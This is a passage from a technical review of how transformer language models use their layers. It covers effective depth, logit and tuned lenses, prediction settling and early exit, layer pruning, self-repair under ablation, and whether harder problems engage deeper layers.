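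Scaling every token's state to the same length keeps a few long states from dominating the average. The gap below the reference then rises from 24 to 41 percent in Llama and from 21 to 42 percent in Mistral. The differences between families also largely disappear. Among models with at least 0.8 billion parameters, all except Gemma lie about 40 to 45 percent below the reference. This suggests that much of the clustering by family comes from differences in how strongly a few long states dominate the unscaled average. Gahtan and colleagues interpret the clustering as a sign that design and training choices shape the stream.

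Gemma 3 12B was the only model above the reference, although its first token was at most 11 times as long as the others. It fell 34 percent below the reference when the researchers gave all tokens equal length. It also fell below when they used only the second token of each passage, or when they removed the main direction of variation from each layer. Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model they tried, was also above the reference, while Gemma 3 4B was close to it.

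Gemma 3 has two extra normalisation steps that might explain the anomaly. One acts on the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network before they are added to the residual stream. When Gahtan and colleagues switched it off in the trained models, all three sizes fell to about 48 percent below the reference. The other acts on the vectors from which attention computes its weights, and switching it off raised the models to 47 to 66 percent above the reference.

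The architecture alone does not cause the anomaly, however. With random weights, the 4B model was 44 percent below the reference, and a 270-million-parameter version was still 41 percent below it after a short training run. The anomaly probably depends on scale, long training or something specific to the released models.

### Training and the strength of the residual connection

In OLMo 2, the gap hardly changes during training. The 1B model was already about 40 percent below the reference after 21 billion tokens of training text, and the 13B model stayed between 40 and 43 percent below it from its initial weights through 5 trillion tokens. If the gap came from refinement that models learn slowly, it should widen as training proceeds.

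In Pythia 1.4B, the gap narrowed from 44 percent at 2 billion training tokens to 26 percent at 300 billion. When the tokens' states are scaled to equal length, the gap in the finished model is 42 percent, so the narrowing may partly reflect the growth of a few very long states.

Gahtan and colleagues also tested the residual connection directly. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the text of Shakespeare's plays character by character, but multiplied the existing stream by a factor γ each time attention or the feed-forward network added its output. An ordinary transformer has γ = 1. Each layer applies the factor twice, so 56 percent of the old state remains after one layer when γ = 0.75, and 25 percent remains when γ = 0.5.

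| γ | Share of the old state kept per layer | Effective depth | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.13 | 3.46 |
| 0.75 | 56% | 1.10 | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.49 | 3.35 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 3.22 | 3.35 |

The loss at γ = 1 is high because the model overfit; it had reached a loss of 1.56 earlier in training. The models with γ of 0.5 or less never did better than predicting each character from its overall frequency. In this experiment, weakening the residual connection substantially raised effective depth only when training failed.

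At γ = 0.75, only 56 percent of the old state survived each layer, yet neighbouring states still had an average CKA of 0.95. The layers must have written back much the same distinctions between passages. The experiment used one very small model and two or three runs per setting, so it does not establish that large language models would behave the same way.

### Why low effective depth does not mean wasted layers

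An effective depth of 1.47 is less than 5 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, but Gahtan and colleagues reject the interpretation that the model wastes the other 95 percent. The ratio of effective depth to layer count falls as models get deeper, whether or not the added layers are useful. A 32-layer model in which every layer contributes something unrelated would have an effective depth of only 1.94, or 6 percent of its layers. With 64 such layers, the share would be 3 percent.

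CKA also misses changes that affect the output. Suppose the two entries of a small stream are the scores for two candidate tokens, and a layer swaps them for every passage, turning (3, 4) into (4, 3), for example. The higher-scoring token changes every time, but the CKA between the states before and after the layer is 1. More generally, a layer that rotates all states into a form the output step can use would have a large effect on predictions and none on effective depth.

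Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower ratio of effective depth to layer count scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (correlation −0.90), so a low ratio isn't a sign of a weak model. The correlation doesn't show that a low ratio helps, because the better models were also generally larger and deeper. Gahtan and colleagues also found that effective depth is a poor guide to which layers can be removed. Csordás and colleagues' argument that models underuse their depth doesn't rest only on effective depth, as they also skipped layers and observed the effects.

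### What size and direction leave open

The length of an update and its angle with the state don't determine how much it changes the prediction. For example, a stream could have three entries, where the first has no effect on the choice of token and the other two are the scores for tokens A and B. The state (100, 2, 1.9) favours A. Adding (50, 0, 0), which is about half as long as the state, leaves A ahead. Adding (0, 0, 0.2), which is about 0.2 percent as long, puts B ahead.

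Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, looked for a similar contrast in trained models by splitting each update into a predictable part and a remainder. For a given token's state, Yoo took the most similar states of other tokens and fitted a simple map from those states to the same tokens' states at the next layer. The map takes one token's state at a time as input, so unlike attention, it can't use information from the rest of the text.

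The predicted update pointed in almost the same direction as the real one. The remainder often lay more than 60 degrees away from the predicted update. Yoo then replaced the real state with the predicted one and ran the remaining layers. In four Pythia models, larger errors in the predicted state tended to change the output more, with average rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.91. In DistilGPT2, the correlation was only 0.32.

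Yoo concludes that most of an update re-expresses what is already in the state, and that the computation that matters for the output is concentrated in the remainder. The correlations are consistent with this but don't establish it, because almost any larger disturbance to a state should change the output more. To show that the remainder has a special role, one would need to compare its effect with that of random disturbances of the same length.

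## What each layer would predict if the model stopped there

Researchers also decode the state at each layer as if that layer were the last, because an update's length and angle don't determine its effect on the prediction.

### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the simplest way of doing this, the logit lens, in 2020. If W is the unembedding matrix and u(l) is the update from layer l, the real prediction of a model with N layers is

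softmax(W · norm(h(l) + u(l) + u(l+1) + … + u(N)))

The logit lens leaves out all the updates still to come:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(W · norm(h(l)))

The logit lens needs no training, and in GPT-2 its decoded predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. But it works only if intermediate layers store information in a form that the output step can decode, and in some models they don't. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction at more than half the layers was often the last input token. After "The cat sat on the", for example, the lens would return "the". This is probably because the stream starts as that token's embedding. If the token's embedding and unembedding vectors are similar, the token keeps a high score until later layers overwrite it, so before then the lens shows what remains of the input instead of a prediction.

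The logit lens is also biased towards some tokens. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, both at the final layer (p) and through the lens (q). They then computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two averages, which is the sum over all tokens of p × log₂(p/q). In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the final layer gave a typical token roughly 16 to 32 times the probability that the lens did. By comparison, the divergence between the final layers of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size, was 0.0068 bits.

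They identify two causes. The updates from later layers don't average to zero, so leaving them out removes a constant that the output step may rely on. The directions that carry information also drift from layer to layer, and the output step is fitted only to the directions in the last layer.

### The tuned lens and the work it adds

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems. It adds a trained vector b(l) and a trained matrix A(l) for each layer:

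tuned lens at layer l = softmax(W · norm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)))

Training adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, and leaves the model unchanged.

To see what the vector does, ignore normalisation and suppose that a state consists of two scores, one for token A and one for token B. The state is (2, 1), and the later layers add (0, 3) whatever the input. The logit lens predicts A with 73 percent probability. The model ends at (2, 4) and predicts B with 88 percent probability, as does a tuned lens that has learned b = (0, 3). This correction is reasonable because an addition that is the same for every input contains no information about any particular one.

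The matrix is harder to justify. Suppose instead that the first entry records that a text is about France, the second is the score for "Paris", and a later layer adds the first entry to the second. A trained matrix can do the same addition. The lens would then show "Paris" at a layer where the state holds only "France", making it look as if the model had already done the addition by that layer.

*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that Gurnee and colleagues observed this kind of error. When a prompt required an intermediate step that the model did not write out, the tuned lens tended to skip to the final answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the tuned lens does this more than the logit lens. However, the correction can't reproduce everything the later layers do. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that the correction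 is linear, so it misses information that becomes useful only after a later feed-forward network transforms it nonlinearly.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) shows how much the choice of lens matters in a 12-layer model. The table gives the share of 204,800 tokens for which each lens ranked the correct next token first.

| Layer (numbered 0 to 11) | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
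| 3 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 9 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 11 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Between layers 9 and 11, accuracy rises by 9.5 points under the logit lens but only 4.1 under the tuned lens. Over half of the logit-lens rise could therefore come from the state changing into a form that the output step can use. It could also come from real computation in these layers that the tuned lens attributes to earlier ones. The table doesn't show which explanation is right.

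Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on information that the model uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the state that most affected the lens's output. They then erased the information along each direction and ran the remaining layers. The directions that most affected the lens's output also tended to have the most effect on the model's output (rank correlation 0.89). The lens was therefore using content that the model also uses, although the model may not yet have turned that content into a prediction at layer 18.

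Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens, that isn't trained to match the final answer. As *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains, it measures how a small change to the state at layer l shifts the final state, averages this effect over many prompts and token positions, and uses the resulting matrix J(l) in place of the remaining layers:

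Jacobian lens at layer l = softmax(W · norm(J(l) · h(l)))

The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J(l) leaves the state unchanged. Early results for the Jacobian lens are mixed. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* proposes a variant that returns fewer incoherent tokens at early layers. So what an early layer appears to predict depends heavily on which lens is used.

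### Do early layers guess common words?

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four models as they continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. In Pythia 6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75 percent of the top predictions at the first layer but 33 percent at the last. Later layers replaced about 80 percent of those early predictions. When the first layer's top prediction was a token outside the thousand most common, later layers almost always replaced it. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". On their account, early layers have gathered little context, so their top predictions are words that are common in general, and later layers replace these with words that fit the passage.

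The lens could produce much the same pattern even if the layer made no prediction. Imagine 100 passages. For 20 of them, the model's final output gives "the" a probability of 100 percent, and for each of the other 80 it gives a different word 100 percent. Suppose the first layer's state contains no information about the passage. The lens then does best on its training objective by returning the average probabilities every time, which are 20 percent for "the" and 1 percent for each other word. Its top prediction is therefore "the" for all 100 passages, and the model's final prediction differs for 80 of them.

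Gupta and colleagues tested whether the lens was responsible. They first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gives each token with the average at the final layer. The two matched even at early layers, so the lens was not giving common words too much probability overall. But the lens in the example would also pass this test, since it gives "the" an average of 20 percent, the same as the model.

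They also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, because the lenses all have the same training objective, whereas common words dominate only in the early layers. This rules out a uniform bias, but a lens could still fall back on word frequency when the state contains little it can decode, which would happen less and less as the state fills with context.

In their third and more informative control, they retrained the lens for Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, so that it counted about as much as a much rarer word. "The" was still the second most frequent top prediction at early layers. A lens that only repeated its training frequencies should have ranked "the" first far less often. However, the test reduced the weight of only that word, and a correction learned for another common word, such as "a", might raise "the"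 as well.

The logit lens gives the opposite result, with rare tokens dominating the early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode early states, and note that the rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens, so a meaningless prediction would usually fall in it. Their explanation is plausible given the faults of the logit lens, but the lens still doesn't independently confirm the early guesses.

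Early states must contain some information about the passage, because otherwise the tuned lens would return the same token for every passage. They contain at least the current word, which is often enough to make some common words likelier than others. So "guess" is a fair name for the best prediction that a linear correction can extract from the state. Researchers would need to intervene on the model to show that later layers use this guess. For example, they could remove whatever makes "the" likelier from the early state and check whether later layers behave differently.

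### Agreement with the final prediction

Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens to study what the second half of Llama 3.1 70B does. At each layer, they measured the KL divergence between the decoded prediction and the final one, and counted how many top-five tokens the two shared. From about the middle of the network, the divergence fell and the overlap rose sharply. Updates also become smaller relative to the state at roughly this point, and switch from erasing to strengthening. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the current token.

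These separate measurements change at about the same depth, which is evidence of a real change in the middle of the network. The lens result alone is weaker evidence, because agreement with the final output would also rise if the first half of the network had already worked out the prediction in a form the logit lens can't read and the second half translated it.

The depth at which the rise happens also varies between models. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) used cosine similarity to compare each layer's logits with the final ones. In Llama 2 7B, similarity rose early and smoothly. In newer models such as Llama 3 8B, it stayed fairly low through most of the network and rose sharply only near the end. Pythia 12B changed in the same direction during training, with its middle layers becoming less similar to its last layer.

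### When a prediction settles

These averages don't show when the model arrives at a particular token. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, measured this in six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. A token's settling layer is the earliest layer from which the top prediction matches the final one and never changes again. If t(l) is the top token decoded after layer l, then

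settling layer = the smallest l for which t(m) = t(N) at every layer m from l to N

Dividing by the number of the last layer, with the first numbered 0, gives a settling depth between 0 and 1.

Suppose the top predictions in a six-layer model, from first layer to last, are "the", "Paris", "Lyon", "Paris", "Paris" and "Paris". The final answer, "Paris", first appears at the second layer but stays the top prediction only from the fourth. Gupta and colleagues mostly record the first appearance, which makes the model seem to reach its answer earlier, but they found similar patterns when they used the last change instead. Chen and colleagues (2026) measure reasoning effort with a related count, the deep-thinking ratio.

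If tokens settled evenly across depth, about 25 percent would do so in the last quarter of the layers. Hu found 33 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, more than half in each of the other five models, and 85 percent in gpt-oss-20B. The median settling depth in gpt-oss-20B was 0.87, or layer 20 in a network with layers numbered 0 to 23.

The models continued only nine prompts, always choosing the most likely token. Llama 3.1 8B, which settled earliest, was also the most repetitive, and one of its 2,048-token outputs contained just 45 different tokens. Repeated text is easy to predict, which could explain why Llama settled early. Llama was also the only model with no further training after pretraining. This may matter too, since Wei and colleagues found that the logits of an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B approached their final values later than those of the base version.

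Hu also used the logit lens, which can misread a prediction that is already there and make it appear to settle later than it did. Results from Belrose and colleagues suggest that the choice of lens affects this measure. For each multiple-choice question, they compared the layer at which Pythia 12B's prediction settled with how late in training the model had fixed its answer. With the tuned lens, questions learned later in training tended to settle at later layers on all 11 reported tasks, with rank correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, the relationship was reversed on two of those tasks.

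### Stopping early

Once a token's prediction has settled, a model could in principle skip the remaining layers to save computation, a technique known as early exit. The savings are limited because predictions settle late. In Hu's five dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the layers above the average settling layer held 7 to 24 percent of the parameters. Hu treats this as the most that an ideal early-exit rule could skip on average. Skipping even that much would require further changes to the model, because processing later tokens involves attention to this token's states in the upper layers, which the model would not have computed.

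Wei and colleagues tested early exit on exam questions (MMLU) and maths problems (GSM8K). They stopped the model once a layer's logits were similar enough to the final ones, although this similarity wouldn't be available in practice. They chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers without losing more than five percentage points of accuracy.

| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K |
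|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.3% | 4.5% |

A better stopping rule could exceed these figures, which Wei and colleagues describe as an upper bound. Similar scores can rank different tokens first. For example, (3, 2.9) and (2.9, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.999 but different top tokens. A rule based on similarity therefore needs a very strict threshold, while one that detected when the top token had settled could stop then without changing it. The test also used the models almost unmodified, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning or trained output steps at intermediate layers can improve early exit.

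gpt-oss-20B skipped the most layers here, even though it settled latest in Hu's study. Wei and colleagues' measurements suggest why. The model's logits resembled the final ones from early on, but tokens with nearly equal scores kept switching ranks. Any change in the top-scoring token makes the settling layer later, however small the difference in score.

### Do late layers only polish?

When read with the logit lens, the top token often changes in the last quarter of the layers. This conflicts with the idea that late layers only adjust probabilities around an answer that is already fixed. It is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' view that late layers refine the distribution, because a layer can change which token ranks first while keeping the same five candidates.

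Hu found that the lens's probabilities usually became concentrated on fewer tokens around the middle of the network, before the top token settled. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) found that in GPT-2 XL, the second-ranked token settled at a later layer than the first, the third settled later still, and so on. The layers after the top token settles don't affect the output if the model always picks the likeliest token, but they do if it samples from several candidates.

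In some cases late layers make the prediction worse. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a sentence-comparison task preceded by worked examples with wrong answers. The accuracy of the predictions decoded from each layer peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) used artificial sequences whose true next-token probabilities were known. The tuned lens's predictions from intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output. The lens can't have learned the true probabilities directly, because it was trained to match the model's own output. The paper suggests that later layers may apply expectations learned from ordinary text, which don't suit artificial sequences.

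## What happens when layers are removed, swapped or redesigned

To test whether a model needs a layer, researchers delete layers, change their order or train networks with a different design, and then check how well the resulting model performs. Measuring a layer's update, or decoding the state after it, doesn't show whether the model needs that layer.

### From image networks to language models

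In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet that sorts small images into ten classes. The network had 54 blocks of two layers each, and when one is deleted, the state passes to the next block unchanged. Deleting any single block made no noticeable difference, except that deleting one of the few that shrink the image did modest harm. In VGG, an image network without residual connections, deleting any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. With 10 blocks deleted, the ResNet misclassified only about 20 percent of images. Swapping more pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually.

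Veit and colleagues explain this by treating the network as a collection of paths. The signal can go through each block or bypass it, so 54 blocks give 2^54 paths. Deleting 10 blocks leaves only one path in 1,024. The damage is limited because most of the training signal came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, and short paths are more likely to avoid the deleted blocks. After 10 random deletions, a path through 5 blocks has a 34 percent chance of surviving, compared with about 0.04 percent for a path through 27 blocks, the average length. The explanation is approximate because each block is a nonlinear function of its whole input, so its output doesn't split into one contribution per path.

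Three papers from 2024 applied these experiments to language models. According to Csordás and colleagues, Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers, except near the beginning and end of the network. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers with little effect on its MMLU score, but its maths performance fell. Men and colleagues proposed a rule called Block Influence for choosing which layers to remove. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule as removing the layers whose output state is most similar in direction to their input state.

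Pruning by Block Influence tends to remove layers whose updates are short relative to the state. If an update is perpendicular to the state and a tenth as long, the cosine between the states before and after it is 0.995, whatever information the update carries. A short update can still determine which token the model predicts, so a layer that barely changes the state may still be necessary.

### What pruning damages first

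Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the pruned models on answers generated by the original models. Llama 3.1 8B recovered about 90 percent of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but 63 percent on tests that require writing an answer, such as maths problems and coding tasks.

These percentages make the multiple-choice results look better than they are, because a model can get a good part of the score by guessing. If a model's score falls from 70 to 64 percent on a test with two options per question, the model keeps 91 percent of its score but only 70 percent of its margin over guessing. On GSM8K, where the model must produce a number, guessing scores close to zero.

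Even so, pruning cut Llama's accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K from 79.3 to 0.9 percent. Shrestha and colleagues then retrained all its remaining weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems, and accuracy peaked at 51.5 percent. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 89.4 to 2.1 percent and recovered to 65.2 percent. Mistral 7B, which originally scored 46.1 percent, recovered to only 11.3 percent. More training may not be enough for full recovery. A released Llama model with half its layers removed was trained on about 94 billion tokens and then fine-tuned further, but it reached only 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the score of its unpruned counterpart. Shrestha and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive because the model differs from the others in several ways, and they don't claim that full recovery is impossible.

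Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama damaged its arithmetic itself. Shrestha and colleagues tested the model on 200 sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, looking only at the first token of each answer, and accuracy fell substantially. They used the first token because errors accumulate over a written solution, and a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will complete a ten-step solution correctly only 60 percent of the time. The layers whose removal hurt accuracy on these sums largely matched those whose removal hurt it on GSM8K.

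Garbled or repetitive text doesn't explain the failures either. In Qwen and Llama, the text stayed largely fluent near the layers whose removal made maths and coding scores collapse. Mistral rambled without layer 24, but only after giving a valid answer. Some losses were quite specific. Without layer 23, for example, Qwen made many more errors matching parentheses in its code. News summaries held up much better than maths or code.

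The effect of removing layers seems to depend on a test's subject as well as its format. MathQA is a maths test with multiple-choice answers, so the model doesn't have to write out a solution. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, removing layers hurt performance on MathQA across more of the network than it did on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. But accuracy on MathQA fell by at most 6 percentage points, far less than on GSM8K, where it collapsed.

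### How far the effect of a skipped layer spreads

Pruning studies measure the model's final score. Csordás and colleagues also measured what skipping a layer does to the layers after it. They first ran a maths problem through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded every layer's update. Then they ran the same text again, but passed the state straight past one layer, so that this layer added nothing. Finally, they compared each later layer's update in the two runs. If u(l) is the normal update from layer l and u′(l) is its update in the altered run, then

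relative change at layer l = length of (u(l) − u′(l)) / length of u(l)

For example, if a layer normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) after the skip, the difference has length 1 and the normal update has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2. Some layers might matter only rarely, so the researchers took the largest change over all tokens in ten problems.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network considerably changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but altered the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer did. Csordás and colleagues conclude that late layers are important for the current prediction and work mostly independently of one another.

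This independence may arise partly because late updates are small compared with the state, so removing one hardly changes the next layer's input.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only for tokens up to that position, and measured changes only at later tokens, so any effect had to pass through attention. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. Some decline with depth is inevitable, because no attention follows the last layer and its update can't reach later tokens. But that doesn't explain why the effect fades from the middle of an 80-layer network, where many layers of attention remain.

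The pattern was the same in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B but weaker in Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, late layers also had little effect on later tokens. The results of many early layers had little effect on them either until about layer 40, where a single layer appeared to gather most of the information from earlier tokens. The early layers seemed to accumulate information for later use without building on one another.

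These experiments keep the text fixed, but when a model writes its own text, a late layer can affect everything that follows by changing which token the model writes. If skipping a late layer turns a 7 into an 8 halfway through a calculation, every later step starts from the wrong number. A layer can therefore have almost no effect on later tokens in these experiments and still be essential for solving a maths problem.

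### Three meanings of "redundant"

Researchers call layers redundant when they are similar, removable or independent, but these properties don't always occur together. Suppose token A leads token B by 0.5 points when the state enters the last ten layers. Each of those layers adds 0.1 to B's score, whatever the others have done, so B finishes 0.5 ahead.

The ten layers are similar because they all make the same change, and independent because none relies on another's output. If we remove any one of them, B would still win by 0.4, but if we remove six, A wins. Deleting one layer at a time would therefore make all ten look unnecessary, although the model needs at least six of them to choose B.

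Effective depth and cosines between states measure only similarity. Pruning tests whether layers can be removed, but only for the task used. Gromov and colleagues could delete layers without lowering MMLU scores much, but those layers were needed for maths. The experiments by Csordás and colleagues are mainly evidence of independence between layers. A model might be able to run independent layers side by side instead of one after another, but it may still need all of them.

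A layer can also be removable without being similar to its neighbours or independent of them, because later layers may respond to its absence.

### When later layers make up for a missing one

Removing a component, or overwriting its output, is called ablation. If the rest of the network compensates for the loss, researchers call this self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it by comparing what a component adds directly to the correct token's score with how far the score falls when the component is ablated. If an attention head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varies widely from token to token, and removing a head sometimes raises the score.

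McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter version of the language model Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output from other prompts. When they did this to attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

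This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that dropout causes self-repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component can be important even if ablating it has little effect.

How badly ablation misleads depends on how other layers compensate. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the correct token's score. In one model, a backup layer adds 0.7, but only when the first layer is missing. In another, a later layer always subtracts 70 percent of whatever the first layer adds. Ablating the first layer lowers the final score by 0.3 in both models, from 1 to 0.7 in the first and from 0.3 to 0 in the second. This drop greatly understates the layer's normal role in the first model, where the layer was supplying the whole score. In the second model, 0.3 is the layer's true net effect,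 although its direct contribution is 1.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to tell these two mechanisms apart by changing a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Four language models judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers paired each statement with a version that differed in one detail and had the opposite answer, then set the neurons to values between and beyond the ones they take for the two versions. The dose λ is 1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value for the opposite version, and 0 halfway between.

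A backup that switches on should do nothing until much of the signal has gone. A component that always opposes the signal should instead respond in proportion to the dose, so its contribution to the verdict should follow a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γ × λ

A negative γ means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 later components that the neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9 percent of each component's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that apparent self-repair is the release of opposition that was already there. This fits the finding by Patrawala and colleagues that a layer adjusts its correction when the strength of the previous layer changes.

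The same scale shows that setting a neuron to zero doesn't necessarily remove its signal. Suppose its value is 6 for a true statement and 4 for the false version. The neutral value is then 5, and zero lies at a dose of −5, far beyond the value for the false version. Setting the neuron to zero therefore produces an exaggerated signal that the statement is false.

The evidence for constant opposition is strong on this task, but the task is narrow. The models answered with a single token, and the researchers selected components whose outputs were associated with words such as "true" and "false". In the name-copying circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line with a negative slope. These results don't rule out backups that switch on in other tasks or when a whole layer is missing.

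Either mechanism can make an active layer look safe to prune. Removing several layers at once can do much more damage than single deletions suggest, because it may also remove the layers that would have compensated.

### One layer used six times

Balef and colleagues tested whether one layer, used repeatedly, can replace several, as Jastrzębski and colleagues had done with ResNets. They worked with tabular foundation models, transformers that predict a missing column of a table from rows where the answer is known. They first skipped, repeated and swapped layers in six existing models. Skipping an early layer usually did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one did little. The researchers also decoded predictions after each remaining layer and found that the models generally recovered from losing any layer except the first. Repeating some layers slightly improved two of the models.

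One experiment compared three small models trained from scratch: one with six layers, one with a single layer, and one that ran a single layer up to six times. The looped model performed almost the same as the six-layer model with 20 percent as many parameters, while the single layer used once did clearly worse. The looped and six-layer models did the same amount of computation, so the number of steps mattered, and separate weights for each step added little.

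This is good evidence that repeated refinement can be enough for these small models and tasks. It doesn't show that the six separate layers had learned the same computation, because the looped model was trained to reuse its one layer and may have found a different solution. The existing tabular models were sensitive to having their layers swapped, which suggests their layers are not interchangeable.

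The result may not carry over to language models. Balef and colleagues note that language models tolerate layer swaps better than tabular models do, but depend more on their last layer. They also cite work by Sun and colleagues in which repeating one layer of a trained language model severely damaged performance. That layer wasn't trained to be repeated, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model trained with a loop would do.

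### Making a layer's influence independent of the stream's length

Figliolia and Millidge redesigned the transformer to test another possible cause of weak late layers, the growth of the residual stream. In an ordinary transformer, a perpendicular update of length 1 turns a state of length 4 by 14 degrees, but a state of length 8 by only 7. Their norm-agnostic network stores the state's direction and length separately. It removes the part of each layer's output that points along the state, scales the rest to a standard length, and multiplies it by a learned strength. A strength of 0.25 then turns the state by 14 degrees, whatever its length.

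The researchers trained models with 18 to 40 layers on 50 billion tokens each, making the deeper ones narrower to keep the number of parameters about the same. The new design lowered training loss, most of all in the deepest models. It also raised accuracy on HellaSwag from 50.8 to 51.7 percent in the 18-layer model and from 51.5 to 53.4 percent in the 40-layer model. In the ordinary models, the total amount of turning levelled off as depth increased, but in the new ones it kept rising almost in proportion to the number of layers. Because the design controls the turning directly, the turning is weak evidence of useful work. The lower loss better supports the conclusion that late layers in the ordinary models had been underused.

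These results support the idea that the architecture is partly responsible for weak late layers. They don't show that growth in length is the specific cause, because the new design changes several other things too. It gives each layer a learned gate that adjusts its strength for each token, and removes the final normalisation before the output step. A simpler version that only scaled each layer's output to match the length of the stream was too unstable to train well. The best results also came from starting with strengths that shrink with depth, as they would if each layer added a perpendicular update of the same length. However, training later evened out the average turn per layer.

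Figliolia and Millidge also trained versions that skip a layer for any token whose state the layer would turn only slightly, and add a fixed learned vector instead. In a 22-layer model, skipping 40 percent of these computations raised the training loss from 2.337 to 2.376. At a 20 percent skipping rate, using the saved computation to train on more text gave almost the same loss as running every layer. The stream's length no longer weakened late layers in these models, yet skipping many of the steps raised the loss only slightly, so growth in length can't be the only reason that networks tolerate missing layers.

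## Whether harder problems use more layers

Every token passes through all of a model's layers, however easy the problem, but harder problems could still depend on more of them. A model could name the mother of Ann's teacher in a single pass by finding the teacher in one layer and looking up the teacher's mother in a later one. Longer chains of this kind would need more layers, because a layer can only use results from earlier layers. Experiments have given conflicting evidence about whether trained models work this way.

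### Benchmarks show no extra depth

Csordás and colleagues turned their layer-skipping experiments into a depth score. A layer's importance, e(l), is the average change that skipping it for earlier tokens makes to later layers' updates at later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

depth score = (sum of l × e(l) over all layers) / (sum of e(l) over all layers)

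If the importances of four layers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2. If they are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is 3.

The researchers calculated the score for 20 problems at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of hard maths problems, and for 20 questions at each number of hops in MQuAKE, where a hop is one link in a chain of facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty level or number of hops in Llama 3.1 70B, and the same was true in Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models.

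In an individual problem, replacing one token's state at one layer with an average, uninformative state shows how deep into the network the model still uses that token. If a model solved an arithmetic problem step by step through its layers, the numbers in later steps should stay important for longer. When Llama was tested this way, all the numbers mattered until about the middle of the network and very little after that. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but replacing states in the second half of the network again had little effect.

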